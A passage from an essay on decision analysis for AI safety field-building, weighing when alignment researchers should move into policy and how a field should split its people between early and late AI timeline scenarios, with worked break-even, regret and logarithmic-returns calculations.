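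How late a researcher can move depends on the job. A technical specialist can answer a legislator's question after a short course on how government works, but becoming someone officials consult before they draft a rule may take years. If it takes three, a researcher who moves in January 2027 could fill that role from 2030, and one who moves in January 2029 only from 2032. If a law is drafted in 2031, the second researcher could use AI to write an excellent submission in an afternoon, but would not yet be someone officials consult beforehand.

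## Which mistake costs more?

The ten-person team could lose something by leaving too early or too late. To choose, it has to judge how large and how likely each loss is.

Suppose that at the start of 2027 the whole team must either run experiments for two more years or move into policy. The numbers in this example are illustrative. A choice's loss is how much worse it turns out than the other choice would have, in arbitrary units, so the better choice in each scenario has a loss of zero.

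### The break-even probability

In the simplest version, reliable automation arrives soon with probability p and late otherwise. If automation arrives soon and the team has stayed, the team moves too late and loses L. If automation arrives late and the team has already moved, the team moved too early and loses E.

The expected loss, which is the average loss weighted by probability, is p × L for staying and (1 − p) × E for moving. The team should therefore move if

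p × L > (1 − p) × E, or equivalently p > E / (E + L).

If E is 3 and L is 4, the break-even probability is 3/7, or about 43%. The team should then move if it thinks the chance of reliable automation arriving soon is above 43%, even if that chance is below 50%. But if moving early were three times as bad as moving late, the team should stay until it was 75% sure that reliable automation would arrive soon.

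Weather forecasters have used a version of this rule since the early twentieth century, according to *Predictability and economic value*. If salting a road costs $1,000 and ice on an unsalted road costs $5,000, then salting needlessly wastes $1,000 and wrongly failing to salt costs a net $4,000. The break-even chance of ice is 1,000 / (1,000 + 4,000), or 20%.

A planner who can't put numbers on the losses can use the rule backwards, starting from the probability p that action is needed and working out how lopsided the losses must be to justify acting. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024) suggest this for doctors in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*. Acting makes sense only if wrongly failing to act would be more than (1 − p)/p times as bad as acting needlessly. In one of their examples, a woman has bacteria in her urine but no symptoms, and a 6% chance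 of developing them. Antibiotics would be worthwhile only if under-treating her were more than about 16 times as bad as over-treating her. They doubt that it is, so they would wait.

A team that sees a 20% chance of reliable automation soon should move only if moving late would be more than four times as bad as moving early. It may be able to judge that without choosing a unit of loss.

### Adding unreliable automation

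The two-scenario rule leaves out unreliable automation that arrives soon. Call the loss from moving in that case U, and set it at 6.

| Scenario | Probability | Loss if the team stays | Loss if the team moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable automation soon | 0.5 | L = 4 | 0 |
| Unreliable automation soon | 0.2 | 0 | U = 6 |
| Automation late | 0.3 | 0 | E = 3 |
| Expected loss | | 2.0 | 2.1 |

Staying costs 0.5 × 4 = 2.0 and moving costs 0.2 × 6 + 0.3 × 3 = 2.1, so the team stays.

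U is larger than E because missing experiments are easier to notice and fix than unreliable ones. If automation is late, everyone can see that nobody is running the experiments, and a funder can hire people to run them. If automation is unreliable, the experiments appear to be getting done, and a false result may count as evidence that a model is safe. The zero for staying assumes that the team switches to checking agents' results. If the team ignored those results and carried on with its own experiments, staying would do harm too.

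Now suppose the team looks only at how much research agents can do, and so counts unreliable automation as reliable. It puts the probability of reliable automation at 0.7. The expected loss then seems to be 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 from staying and 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 from moving, so the team moves, and the choice looks clear.

With these numbers the mistake is small, because moving actually loses only 0.1 more than staying. But the team would calculate a loss of 2.8 for staying and 0.9 for moving however the 70% was divided between reliable and unreliable automation. If the true split were 30% reliable and 40% unreliable, staying would lose 1.2 and moving 3.3. The team would move just as confidently and lose 2.1 more than if it had stayed.

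The break-even formula still works with three scenarios if E is the average loss from moving when reliable automation does not come soon. That average is (0.2 × 6 + 0.3 × 3) / 0.5 = 4.2, which raises the break-even probability from 43% to 51%.

All of this assumes that the team's work doesn't affect the probabilities. *The threshold model revisited* considers medical decisions in which probabilities and utilities are not independent, and the team's decision may be similar. By building better tests, the team could make reliable automation slightly more likely. Suppose that, with the team still in research, the reliable scenario is worth 50 units more than the unreliable one. Shifting 0.2 percentage points of probability from unreliable to reliable would then be worth 0.1 units, as much as the whole difference between staying and moving. Policy work could have a similar effect, for instance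 by getting companies to accept outside checks, so this doesn't automatically favour staying.

### Does human work add to AI work or multiply it?

The size of L depends on how much people can still contribute once agents are good. The online essay *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* describes two simple possibilities. In the additive model, solving alignment takes a certain amount of research, and it doesn't matter whether people or AI do it. In the multiplicative model, people direct and judge the AI's research, and they get more out of the AI when they understand the subject better.

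Suppose AI does 900 units of work and the team of ten does 100. If two people leave, human work falls to 80. If total output is the sum of AI and human work, it falls from 1,000 to 980, a loss of 2%. If it is their product, it falls from 90,000 to 72,000, a loss of 20%. With ten times as much AI work, the loss in the additive case shrinks to about 0.2%, but the loss in the multiplicative case is still 20% of a much larger output.

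The essay concludes that research by people today is somewhat marginal if the additive model is right. If the multiplicative model is right, the expertise they build now could be worth ten times as much later.

Economists treat these as two cases among many. They use the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can take the place of another. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) illustrates the idea with elasticities of 0.5, 1 and 5. The standard formula, with equal weight on human and AI work, gives these losses for the same two departures:

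| Can AI work replace human work? | Elasticity | Output lost |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly (the two add) | infinite | 2% |
| Easily | 5 | 3% |
| With some difficulty | 1 | 11% |
| With great difficulty | 0.5 | 18% |
| Not at all | 0 | 20% |

At an elasticity of 1, the formula multiplies the square roots of the two inputs, so doubling both doubles the output. The example multiplies the inputs themselves, so doubling both quadruples the output, and losing a fifth of the human work reduces it by 20% instead of 11%. So 20% is at the high end of how much output might fall.

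Like the elasticity, the share of research tasks that require people could change. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that human labour can limit the pace of AI research if agents help with only some parts of it. In the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), only people can do some research tasks, and the share of such tasks shrinks as AI becomes more capable. The same ten people could therefore be a bottleneck in 2027 and matter very little in 2032.

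The loss of 4 from staying assumes that the team's work only adds to what reliable agents produce. If the team's direction also made those agents more productive, and this was worth 2 units, staying would lose only 2 in that scenario. The expected loss from staying would drop to 1.0, compared with 2.1 for moving, and the decision would no longer be close.

### Which alignment work fits which model

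Work on known failures with good tests looks closest to additive. In the study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, agents did about as well without a human idea to start from, and giving each of five agents a different human idea didn't help either. But all the agents read the same published literature first, so the comparison doesn't show that human ideas are useless to them. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods built on an approach people published in 2023. In a single sycophancy run without the literature review, the agents closed 21% of the gap to a perfect score instead of 29%.

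Past human research may therefore multiply what agents can do, even if another month of research adds little. But this is only a weak reason to keep the team doing research, because agents can read the existing papers whether or not the team stays.

An earlier experiment at Anthropic had a different result. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues studied how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered 23% of the performance the strong model had lost to weak supervision. Nine AI agents recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000. Agents that each started from a different broad direction did much better than agents with no assigned direction, which soon converged on a few approaches. But more detailed guidance seemed to hurt, since in preliminary tests agents did worse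 when they had to follow a fixed workflow or choose from specific ideas Claude had written in advance.

So a little direction had a large effect on the agents' output, as the multiplicative model predicts. But writing nine broad directions doesn't take ten people two years, and the later study suggests that newer agents may not need them. Wen and colleagues also spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' solutions than they would have needed to invent them. However, when they tried one of the best methods on a production-scale model, the improvement was within the noise. They suspect they applied it badly, but someone still has to find out why a method that scored 78% in a small experiment gave no clear improvement in a large one.

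They expect the bottleneck to move to designing evaluations. This fits the multiplicative model well, because a bad test can spoil thousands of experiments that agents optimise against it. The same is true of strategic judgment, in Africa's sense, and of combining evidence into an estimate of risk.

The human factor in the product can also be small or negative. One reader of the essay on the two models got value from a language model only on subjects they almost knew already, and suggested that AI multiplies competence, including negative competence. Bowkis and colleagues count steering a body of research among the tasks that people judge badly, so experts could also steer agents the wrong way.

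Another reader accepted that supervision would matter but doubted that subject knowledge would be the bottleneck for long. The reader expected the lack of safe ways to use the most powerful models to hold researchers up more, and would rather work on that problem. The essay's author replied that nobody can measure whether a deployment is safe enough without the fundamental research in question. Both want people to stay in technical work, but they disagree about which technical work those people should do.

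An experiment could help settle which model is right for a given kind of work. Researchers could give each team either a little or a lot of expert time, and either few or many agents, then compare how many correct conclusions the teams reached. If an extra day of expert time led to the same number of additional correct conclusions regardless of how many agents a team had, the work would be additive. If it led to ten times as many with ten times the agents, the work would be multiplicative. Counting experiments instead of correct conclusions would bias the result towards the additive model. Bowkis and colleagues propose something similar with finished research, varying how people and agents work together and how they review the results.

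Existing data may not be enough to show how easily human and AI work can replace each other. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated this for research labour and computing power in AI research. The two were strong substitutes in one version of the model, but the elasticity of substitution was close to zero in another version that allowed for the growing size of leading-edge experiments. A change in assumptions could presumably also reverse the answer for human and AI work.

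### Minimising the worst regret

The expected losses are only as reliable as the probabilities, and nobody has a firm basis for the 20% chance of unreliable automation. In *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, the economist Charles Manski (2025) recommends that planners without credible probabilities compare choices by regret instead. Regret is the difference between the result of a choice and the best result possible in the same scenario. The planner finds the largest regret that each choice could lead to and picks the choice for which it is smallest.

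The losses in the team's table are already regrets. The worst regret is 4 for staying and 6 for moving, so the team stays, as it did when it minimised expected loss. If it left out the unreliable scenario, the worst regret would still be 4 for staying but only 3 for moving, and the team would move under both methods.

The methods can lead to different decisions if the probabilities change. If the chances were 80% for reliable automation, 5% for unreliable and 15% for late, staying would have an expected loss of 3.2 and moving 0.75. A team that trusted those figures should move. Minimising the worst regret would still favour staying, because this method does not account for how unlikely the worst case is.

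If the team can divide, Manski's formula gives 4 / (6 + 4), or 40%, as the share that should move. With four people in policy and six in research, the regret is 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 if automation is reliable and 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 if it is unreliable. The expected loss is 2.04, barely more than if everyone stays, but the worst regret falls from 4 to 2.4. This assumes that six people get 60% as much done as ten, which may not be true of a small team but is more plausible for a whole field.

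Minimising regret is less pessimistic than maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst-case outcome. Suppose unreliable automation is the worst scenario whatever the team does, and staying makes it slightly less bad. Under maximin, the team should stay, even if staying would lose 40 units under reliable automation. To minimise regret, it should move, because moving would lose only 6 units if automation proved unreliable. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) proves a related result. In the problems it studies, even unlimited data could not fully reveal how well a treatment works, and a decision-maker using maximin keeps the status quo whatever the data show.

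A planner who distrusts the probabilities should first check whether they affect the decision. If the defensible estimates of the probability of reliable automation are all above the break-even point, or all below it, minimising expected loss leads to the same choice whichever one is used. If the estimates run from 40% to 60% and the break-even point is 51%, minimising the worst-case regret is a reasonable way to decide. This method could also help a funder whose advisers agree about the losses but not the probabilities.

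However, a single very unlikely scenario can change which option this method favors. Suppose someone adds a scenario with a one in 1,000 chance in which staying would lead to a loss of 20. The expected loss from staying rises by only about 0.02, but its worst regret jumps from 4 to 20, so under this method the team should now move. A planner who uses it therefore has to choose carefully which scenarios to take seriously, and that choice is still partly a judgment about probability.

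### What the answer depends on most

The example is nearly a tie. The expected losses become equal if one percentage point of probability shifts from unreliable to reliable automation, or if L rises from 4 to 4.2. It is more useful to vary each input over a range of reasonable values, as the table below does while holding the other inputs fixed. Positive numbers favour staying, and negative numbers favour moving.

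| Input | Range | Advantage of staying |
|---|---|---|
| U, the loss from moving if automation is unreliable | 2 to 20 | −0.7 to 2.9 |
| Chance of unreliable automation, taken from the chance of reliable automation | 5% to 40% | −1.4 to 2.1 |
| L, the loss from moving too late | 2 to 8 | 1.1 to −1.9 |
| Chance that automation is late, with the other two in the same ratio | 10% to 60% | −0.7 to 1.3 |
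| E, the loss from moving if automation is late | 1 to 6 | −0.5 to 1.0 |

All five inputs can change the decision, but the two that concern unreliable automation have the largest effect, partly because their guessed ranges are wide. The ranges are wide because we don't yet know the rate of errors that experts miss or how much harm each one does. By contrast, forecasters and companies publish a good deal about when agents will be able to do research, which bears on the fourth row.

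L also needs a close look because it is easy to exaggerate. It depends on the assumption that people will still have policy work to do when AI can reliably do alignment research. *Claims about counterfactual value of interventions given AI assistance should be consistent* objects to a similar asymmetry in another debate, where some people dismiss research on preventing extreme future suffering because aligned AI could do it later, but do not discount other work in the same way. The team would make that mistake if it dismissed its experiments because agents will soon run them, but assumed that only people could write policy papers.

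Some policy work is harder to hand over, and the same post gives the example of reducing the race between AI companies. If the team would mostly write briefings, L might be 2, and staying would cost 1.0 against 2.1 for moving. If it would help rival companies reach an agreement, L might be 6. Staying would then cost 3.0, more than moving, so the team should move.

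## How should a field divide its people among early and late scenarios?

A field of several hundred people can prepare for several futures at once, whereas a team of ten may have to choose one. Some people can do work that is useful only if powerful AI arrives within a few years, while others do work that takes a decade to produce useful results. Most writers on this division focus on when powerful AI will arrive rather than when AI will take over alignment research, and some of their results would change if they used the second date.

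The right split between early and late scenarios depends mainly on diminishing returns, the tendency of each extra person on a problem to add less than the one before. If returns didn't diminish, everyone should prepare for the scenario with more expected value per person.

### From a probability to a headcount

Suppose that 100 people can each prepare for either an early or a late scenario, and that the early one has a 30% chance. Each person's work helps in only one scenario, and success matters equally in both. Returns are logarithmic, so doubling the number of people on a scenario always adds the same value, whether from 5 to 10 or from 40 to 80. If x people prepare for the early scenario, the expected value is

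0.3 × ln x + 0.7 × ln(100 − x).

One more person adds about 0.3/x on the early side or 0.7/(100 − x) on the late side. While the first figure is larger, the field gains by moving someone from late to early. It should stop when the two are equal:

0.3 / x = 0.7 / (100 − x), so x = 30.

The share of people on each scenario matches its probability. Now suppose that 100 others will join the field later, in time to help with the late scenario but not with the early one. The late side will then have 200 − x people, and the condition becomes

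0.3 / x = 0.7 / (200 − x), so x = 60.

If a field expects many newcomers who can help only with the late scenario, most of its current researchers should prepare for the early one, even though it is less likely, because nobody else can. A field of 100 researchers should assign all of them to the early scenario if it expects about 233 or more such newcomers. The real field has been growing by about 21% a year, and five more years of that would multiply it by 2.6. Under the same assumption about newcomers, 78% of today's researchers should then work on the early scenario.

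Small errors in the split do little harm. With no newcomers, a field of 100 people that put 20 or 40 of them on the early scenario instead of 30 would do about as well as 97 or 98 people ideally divided. An even split would do as well as 92 people ideally divided, but leaving only one person on the early scenario would do only as well as 46. A planner should therefore worry more about almost completely neglecting one scenario than about whether the right share for the early one is 25% or 35%.

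### Are the returns really logarithmic?

Owen Cotton-Barratt, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made the case for this curve. He applied it to AI safety in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) and derived it in a separate essay on problems whose difficulty nobody knows even to within a factor of ten.

If a problem might take anywhere from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years to solve, with every factor of ten in that range equally likely, then in Cotton-Barratt's model the chance of success after z researcher-years is ln(z/10) / ln(100,000/10). Every doubling of effort adds 7.5 percentage points. An extra researcher-year adds about 0.011 points once the field has put in 1,000 researcher-years, and a tenth of that after 10,000.

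He also says the model fails when a project includes, for example, 1,000 years of routine work that nobody can skip, because the first few hundred years of work achieve almost nothing, so returns rise before they fall. Checking a large body of automated research might be like that.

The choice of curve matters a good deal. According to *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, the funder Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, treats returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default, but it used a curve with more slowly diminishing returns for the charity evaluator GiveWell. The table applies both curves, and two others for comparison, to the 100 people.

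| Value of an extra person once ten times as many are at work | Early-scenario workers, no newcomers | Early-scenario workers, 100 newcomers on the late side |
|---|---|---|
| unchanged | 0 | 0 |
| 42% of before (GiveWell curve) | 9 | 19 |
| 10% of before (logarithmic) | 30 | 60 |
| 1% of before | 40 | 79 |

GiveWell's curve describes charitable giving, where a funder can often repeat something that already works. Research on a problem of unknown difficulty seems closer to the logarithmic case. But a planner who believes returns diminish slowly would reasonably put far fewer people on an unlikely scenario.

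### Cotton-Barratt's two models

Cotton-Barratt compared the value of a little extra work on two scenarios. In AI-soon, people first face roughly human-level AI within 20 years of his writing. In AI-later, they first face it 20 to 70 years after his writing.

In his first model, the value v of extra work is the probability p of facing the problem, times the chance that the extra work solves it. With logarithmic returns, that chance is proportional to n/r. Here r is all the relevant work that anyone will have done by the time people need a solution, and n measures how useful work done today is, given how little people know about what will help. The ratio is therefore

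v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S).

He asked colleagues for estimates and used the medians. By those estimates, AI-soon was 0.22 times as likely as AI-later, and work on AI-soon was 1.5 times as well aimed because it concerned a nearer future. AI-later would also eventually receive ten times as much work. Multiplying these gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so an extra hour on AI-soon was worth about three times as much as an hour on AI-later, even though AI-soon was much less likely.

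The 30-and-60 example works the same way. With 30 people on the early scenario and newcomers on the way, the ratio is (0.3/0.7) × (170/30), or about 2.4, so more people should move to the early scenario. With 60, it is (0.3/0.7) × (140/60), or 1. Cotton-Barratt's 3.3 likewise means that more people, but not everyone, should have worked on AI-soon. With his other inputs fixed, the ratio falls to 1 when AI-later gets three times as much work as AI-soon instead of ten.

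The first model assumes that work done today has no effect on how much others do later. His second assumes the opposite, that the total work on each problem grows exponentially from whatever people have done so far. An effort that raises the total by 1% today then keeps it 1% higher for ever. With logarithmic returns, a 1% increase is worth the same whenever AI arrives, so future work drops out of the comparison and only past work, h, remains:

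v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S) = 0.22 × 3 = 0.66.

His colleagues' median estimate was that AI-later had already received three times as much work, which makes it harder to add 1% to the total. AI-later still comes out ahead by about half.

The models give different results because the first treats an hour spent on AI-later as a small, fixed addition to a total that will grow to ten times AI-soon's, while in the second the hour's contribution grows along with the total. Cotton-Barratt built them to err in opposite directions and thought the truth lay in between. He concluded that neither kind of work was better by several orders of magnitude, that work on AI-later should mostly aim to attract more work, and, tentatively, that the field should pay more attention to AI-soon.

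The inputs are the weak point. The eight estimates of relative probability ranged from 0.17 to 1.7, and the five estimates of relative future work from 1.4 to 30. With the most extreme combinations of these, the first model's result ranges from 0.12 to 153. His "soon" also ends in 2035. More than half of that period has passed, and few people would now call AI by 2035 a remote possibility, so the estimates are more dated than the formulas.

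### When AI does some of the work

Cotton-Barratt measured future work in dollars or researcher-years and did not treat AI labour separately. If AI systems do alignment research before people need the solution, their work belongs in r too. He does not make the argument that follows, which is inferred from his formulas.

Agents that arrive in time for the early scenario have the opposite effect to newcomers on the late side. If reliable agents do as much useful work as A people, in the early scenario only, the best number of humans to assign to it falls from 30 to 30 − 0.7A. That number is 16 if the agents do the work of 20 people, and zero if they do the work of 43 or more.

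The effect could also go the other way. In Cotton-Barratt's median case, people do one unit of work on AI-soon and ten on AI-later. If agents add nine units to each, the ratio of total work falls from 10 to 1.9, and his answer falls from 3.3 to 0.63. If they add 90 units to AI-later and none to AI-soon, because there is no time to use them, the answer rises to 33. The effect depends on how much time passes between the arrival of the first reliable AI researchers and the point when people need their results.

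Abundant AI labour doesn't guarantee much useful work, either. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a company that divides growing computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. In that model, extra time is valuable only if safety research uses it to produce protection, and nobody knows how productive safety research is. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) also considers how to divide a lab's computing power rather than its staff.

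Agents help more with some kinds of alignment work than with others. They may add a great deal to well-measured experiments, so people have less reason to rush through those in case AI comes soon. They may add almost no reliable labour to judging what a safety test proves, so the case for putting people on the early scenario is as strong as before for that work. Bowkis and colleagues describe a research programme in which people work beside the agents from the start and delegate a growing share of the work to each generation. The people who prepare for an early scenario should therefore concentrate on the work they will be slowest to delegate.

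AI labour also weakens the assumption behind the second model. The number of agents in 2030 will depend on computing power and on what companies choose to run, not on how many alignment researchers there were in 2026, so recruiting one more person today may add a much smaller percentage to later research. But a good set of tests could make every agent's work somewhat more useful, and that kind of gain has high value in the second model.

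### Hedging against early AI, or betting on it

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that because well-informed people disagree, everyone should consider a wide range of dates. His own distribution peaks early and has a long tail, with a median of 2038. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, also has a broad distribution. His most likely year for AI that matches top experts at almost every mental task is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that it will have arrived by then. Ord calculates that Kokotajlo's distribution gives a 28% chance of arrival in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. On those figures, a field that planned only for the next term, the most likely one, would have a 65% chance of planning for the wrong term.

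Ord wants governments, academics and civil society to hedge more, by giving early AI somewhat more attention than its probability would justify. He thinks people who already work on AI risk do this, and suspects that some have gone further and are betting on early AI, neglecting late scenarios as though they didn't matter. He isn't sure, because nobody can see the field's whole portfolio of work.

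The 100-person example shows that a hedge leaves the field in better shape than a bet when its assumptions fail. Suppose the field expects 100 newcomers, so its ideal split is 60 people on the early scenario and 40 on the late one. If the newcomers never come, that split still does as well as 83 people ideally divided. A field that had put 95 people on the early scenario would do only as well as 22 ideally divided.

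One of Ord's two reasons for keeping people on slow projects is that the world will have changed if AI arrives late. Different companies may be in the lead, China may have caught up on chips, and the public may demand rules that seem impossible today. Work tailored to today's companies and officials will be worth less then.

The chance of being too late often reduces the value of slow work less than people assume. Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have an impact, and he gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within that time. If the book would be worthless in that case and unaffected otherwise, it keeps 80% of its expected value. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it is still the best about half the time after accounting for AI.

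The 80% figure depends on Ord's forecast. A book begun this year would keep less than half its value under Kokotajlo's forecast, which has a median of 2030. The 80% figure also leaves out what the writer could have done instead. Ord notes that direct work on AI risk is more neglected now than it will be later, and that this can matter more than the chance of finishing too late.

One reader of the essay thought early scenarios did matter more, so most people should focus on them. The reader also expected work aimed at early AI to remain useful if AI came late, more than work aimed at late AI would if AI came early. If work for the early scenario counts half as much for the late one, the best split of the 100 people, with no newcomers, puts 30 / (1 − 0.5) = 60 on the early scenario.

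### Work that helps in either scenario

Some work is useful whenever AI arrives. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends investments that are useful across scenarios, including evaluation standards, monitoring and safety research, but warns that many preparations may not be ready under the shortest timelines. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says developers need an "anytime" safety approach that they can put in place if AI comes soon.

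Cotton-Barratt preferred a portfolio of separate efforts to a search for one strategy that handles both scenarios well. In the logarithmic model, one more specialist is worth the same in either scenario when the field is split in the best way. Someone whose work counts 60% as much as a specialist's in each scenario is therefore worth 1.2 specialists. General-purpose work is better than specialized work if its percentages for the two scenarios add up to more than 100.

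A good test for deception might be useful whether research automation comes early or late, since developers could use it on this year's models and improve it for later ones, but a research agenda vague enough to suit any future probably wouldn't be useful in both cases.

### Why researchers and funders might aim at different dates

The research organisation Forethought uses "leverage" to mean how much anyone can do about a scenario, which can't be inferred from how likely the scenario is. Its rough note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

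People often argue that early scenarios offer more leverage because they are more neglected and more dangerous. Forethought accepts both points but adds that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the world that survives is a good one. Taylor and MacAskill each estimated the chance of a nearly best possible future, given no takeover, by multiplying four probabilities. Taylor's were:

| Condition | AI by 2027 | AI by 2035 |
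|---|---|---|
| No tiny group seizes almost all power | 76% | 80% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% | 96% |
| People with good enough values have influence | 57% | 65% |
| They avoid failures of reflection and bargaining | 50% | 55% |
| Product | 0.21 | 0.27 |

Dividing 0.27 by 0.21 gives 1.29, so on her estimates, somebody has more leverage in the 2027 scenario if they could reduce takeover risk there by at least 29% more than in the 2035 scenario. MacAskill's figures of 0.044 and 0.068 give a threshold of 1.54. Both rated 2045 well below 2035, mainly because they expect authoritarian governments to have more influence by then.

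Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately would pass this threshold, so they should focus on short timelines. Funders should focus on timelines closer to 2035. If advanced AI arrives very soon, the field will be short of people, not money, because nobody can train staff or build organisations fast enough to spend tens of billions of dollars well. With more time, funders can expand projects gradually. They may also be able to hire AIs as researchers, and could then add any number of equally skilled workers without having to search for them.

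The thresholds don't account for how likely each scenario is. Someone who thought the 2035 scenario twice as likely as the 2027 one would need 2.6 times as much effect in the earlier scenario by Taylor's figures, or 3.1 times by MacAskill's. Taylor and MacAskill describe several of their inputs as illegible guesses and say they could easily have ranked 2027 and 2035 the other way round on another day. The earliest scenario also left almost two years when the note appeared in January 2026, and now leaves only about 13 months.

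So the advice to researchers and funders is more useful than the exact numbers. It suggests that the ten-person team could be right to check next year's models while its funder spends most of its money on training people and founding organisations for the 2030s. The funder could still pay the team, since ten salaries are a small part of a large funder's budget.

Differences in leverage between periods can easily outweigh a moderate difference in how much someone achieves each year. One online essay considers a two-year master's degree in public policy, starting in January 2027, that makes a person 40% more effective from 2029 to 2036. If 15% of the decisions that matter fall before 2029 and 45% between then and 2036, the person loses 15 points of influence by taking the degree and gains 18. If work before 2029 counts three times as much and work after 2036 a third as much, those shares become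 44% and 43%, and the person loses 44 points and gains 17. The multipliers of three and one third come from an internal survey on a slightly different question, and the essay says they could be totally wrong.

In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney weighs similar arguments and suggests planning for the 30th percentile of one's forecast, the date by which AI has a 30% chance of arriving. On Ord's distribution, that is around 2033. The rule is handy for one person, but if a whole field followed it, almost nobody would be ready for 2028 or 2045. Delaney grants that in theory people should consider the effect they would have under every arrival date, weighted by its likelihood.

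### A spending model from 2022

The most elaborate calculation of this kind, in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022), is about money. It models a single funder trying to raise the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with human-level abilities in every domain, goes well. Each year the funder spends some of its capital on research and some on influence over AI developers, and invests the rest. Research and influence together make the world more prepared, and the chance of success rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve.

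Cook and Corlouer found that the best schedule spent 5% to 35% of the capital a year in the 2020s. The rate was highest when they assumed a median AGI date of 2030 and a hard safety problem, and about 12% when they assumed a median of 2040 and medium difficulty. They estimated that actual spending was at most 3% a year, so they concluded that funders should spend faster.

They also looked at what would happen if the funder learned AGI's date shortly beforehand. Compared with having no warning, the funder being able to spend 10% of its money in the final six months raised the model's measure of success by 36%, and being able to spend 20% in the final year raised it by 56%. Unexpectedly, the prospect of a warning also made it better to spend more before the warning. One reader who checked the equations found that the value of spending after the warning wrongly depended on the unit of money,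 so these percentages are especially doubtful. Cook replied that the main results assumed no such spending.

The model is now mainly of historical interest. Its safety budget came from the wealth it attributed to the effective altruism community. More than half of that wealth belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed the following month. Cook also set around 40 inputs himself, some after about five minutes' thought.

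One guess is that influence loses half its value in under three years, as the companies and people in charge change, while research loses about 3% a year. If that is roughly right, a researcher who moves into policy in 2027 has to keep renewing contacts to have the same influence in 2030.

Cook and Corlouer say the model's biggest omission is research by people the funder doesn't control, since enough of it would make the funder's own schedule irrelevant. The model also doesn't represent AI research assistants separately, although a user can approximate them by making research cheaper or more productive near the end. It assumes that spending cannot delay AGI and that returns to spending diminish at the same rate every year, although funders may get better at using large sums. Its most important assumption is that there is one decision-maker, which fits a dominant funder better than a field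 of researchers who each choose for themselves.

### What to do when the forecast is weak

Dividing people between early and late scenarios assumes that planners know which work belongs in each. One researcher, who worked on interpretability and on detecting abnormal behavior inside models, doubted in an online comment that it was the right time for that work. The researcher thought that future AI could probably do much of it faster, and that people might not need it to use the first automated researchers safely.

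The better options seemed to be techniques for using the first AI researchers safely, and work that AI will be slow to take over but that makes other work easy to automate. For instance, people might have to decide what counts as a good explanation of a model's behaviour. Once they have a definition, AI could search for explanations that meet it.

But the researcher saw two reasons not to go too far. Conceptual work is hard to do without some hands-on experiments to inform it. Forecasts of which research AI will automate first are also not very reliable, so the field should perhaps keep a mix that isn't extremely different from the one it would choose if it ignored automation.

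How far a field should move from its normal split depends on how good its forecasts are. Suppose a field would normally divide 100 people evenly between two kinds of research. If it knew that AI would soon automate the first kind, it would put 20 people on that kind and 80 on the second, and it would do the reverse if AI were about to automate the second. With logarithmic returns, the best number of people for the first kind is the average of 20 and 80, weighted by the probability of each scenario. A field that is 90% sure AI will automate the first kind first should put 26 people on it. A field that is 60% sure should put 44 on it, only six fewer than normal.

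Recent experience suggests something between those two. Africa was apparently right that execution would be automated before strategic judgment, but less accurate about how far mathematics would trail machine-learning experiments. A planner can therefore move people away from executing well-specified tasks with some confidence, but should make smaller changes between research areas where the order of automation is less clear.

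### Specialists in a balanced field

A field can get more of both kinds of work done if people specialise than if each person divides their time in the same proportions as the field. Suppose a researcher at an AI company can do 10 units of early-scenario work a year or 4 of late-scenario work, and a student can do 2 or 6. If both split their time evenly, together they produce 6 units of early work and 5 of late work. If each specialises in what they do better, they produce 10 and 6.

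Delaney makes the same point about careers, arguing that people at leading AI companies and in key government posts should focus on very early scenarios, and high-school students on later ones, even if they all share the same forecast. 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* also advises people in a community to specialise and spread out more, and to consider their comparative advantage, or what they do well relative to others.

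The ten-person team is small enough that it should usually commit to one side. In a field of 700 with a 30% chance of the early scenario and no newcomers, the ideal is 210 people on early work. If only 190 are doing it, the tenth member of the team to switch adds almost as much as the first, so the whole team should switch if its members are suited to the work. The split that minimised the team's worst regret, with four people in policy and six staying, protects the team from being badly wrong. But if its members care about how the whole field does, other teams can provide that protection.

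### How separate choices can unbalance a field

Specialisation works only if someone prepares for each scenario. If all 100 people prepared for the scenario they thought more likely, they would all choose the late one, and nobody would prepare for the early one.

Moving to the neglected scenario can also backfire if too many people do it at once. Suppose 20 of the 100 work on the early scenario when the ideal is 30. An extra person there is worth 71% more than on the late side, so everyone on the late side has a reason to move. If half of them move at once, the field ends up with 60 people on early work and 40 on late, and an extra person is now worth 3.5 times as much on the late side. The field's effectiveness falls from about that of 97 ideally divided people to that of 83, even though each person who moved made a sensible choice given what the others were doing beforehand. 80,000 Hours'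 *The value of coordination* warns that this kind of individual reasoning breaks down in a community of thousands who react to one another.

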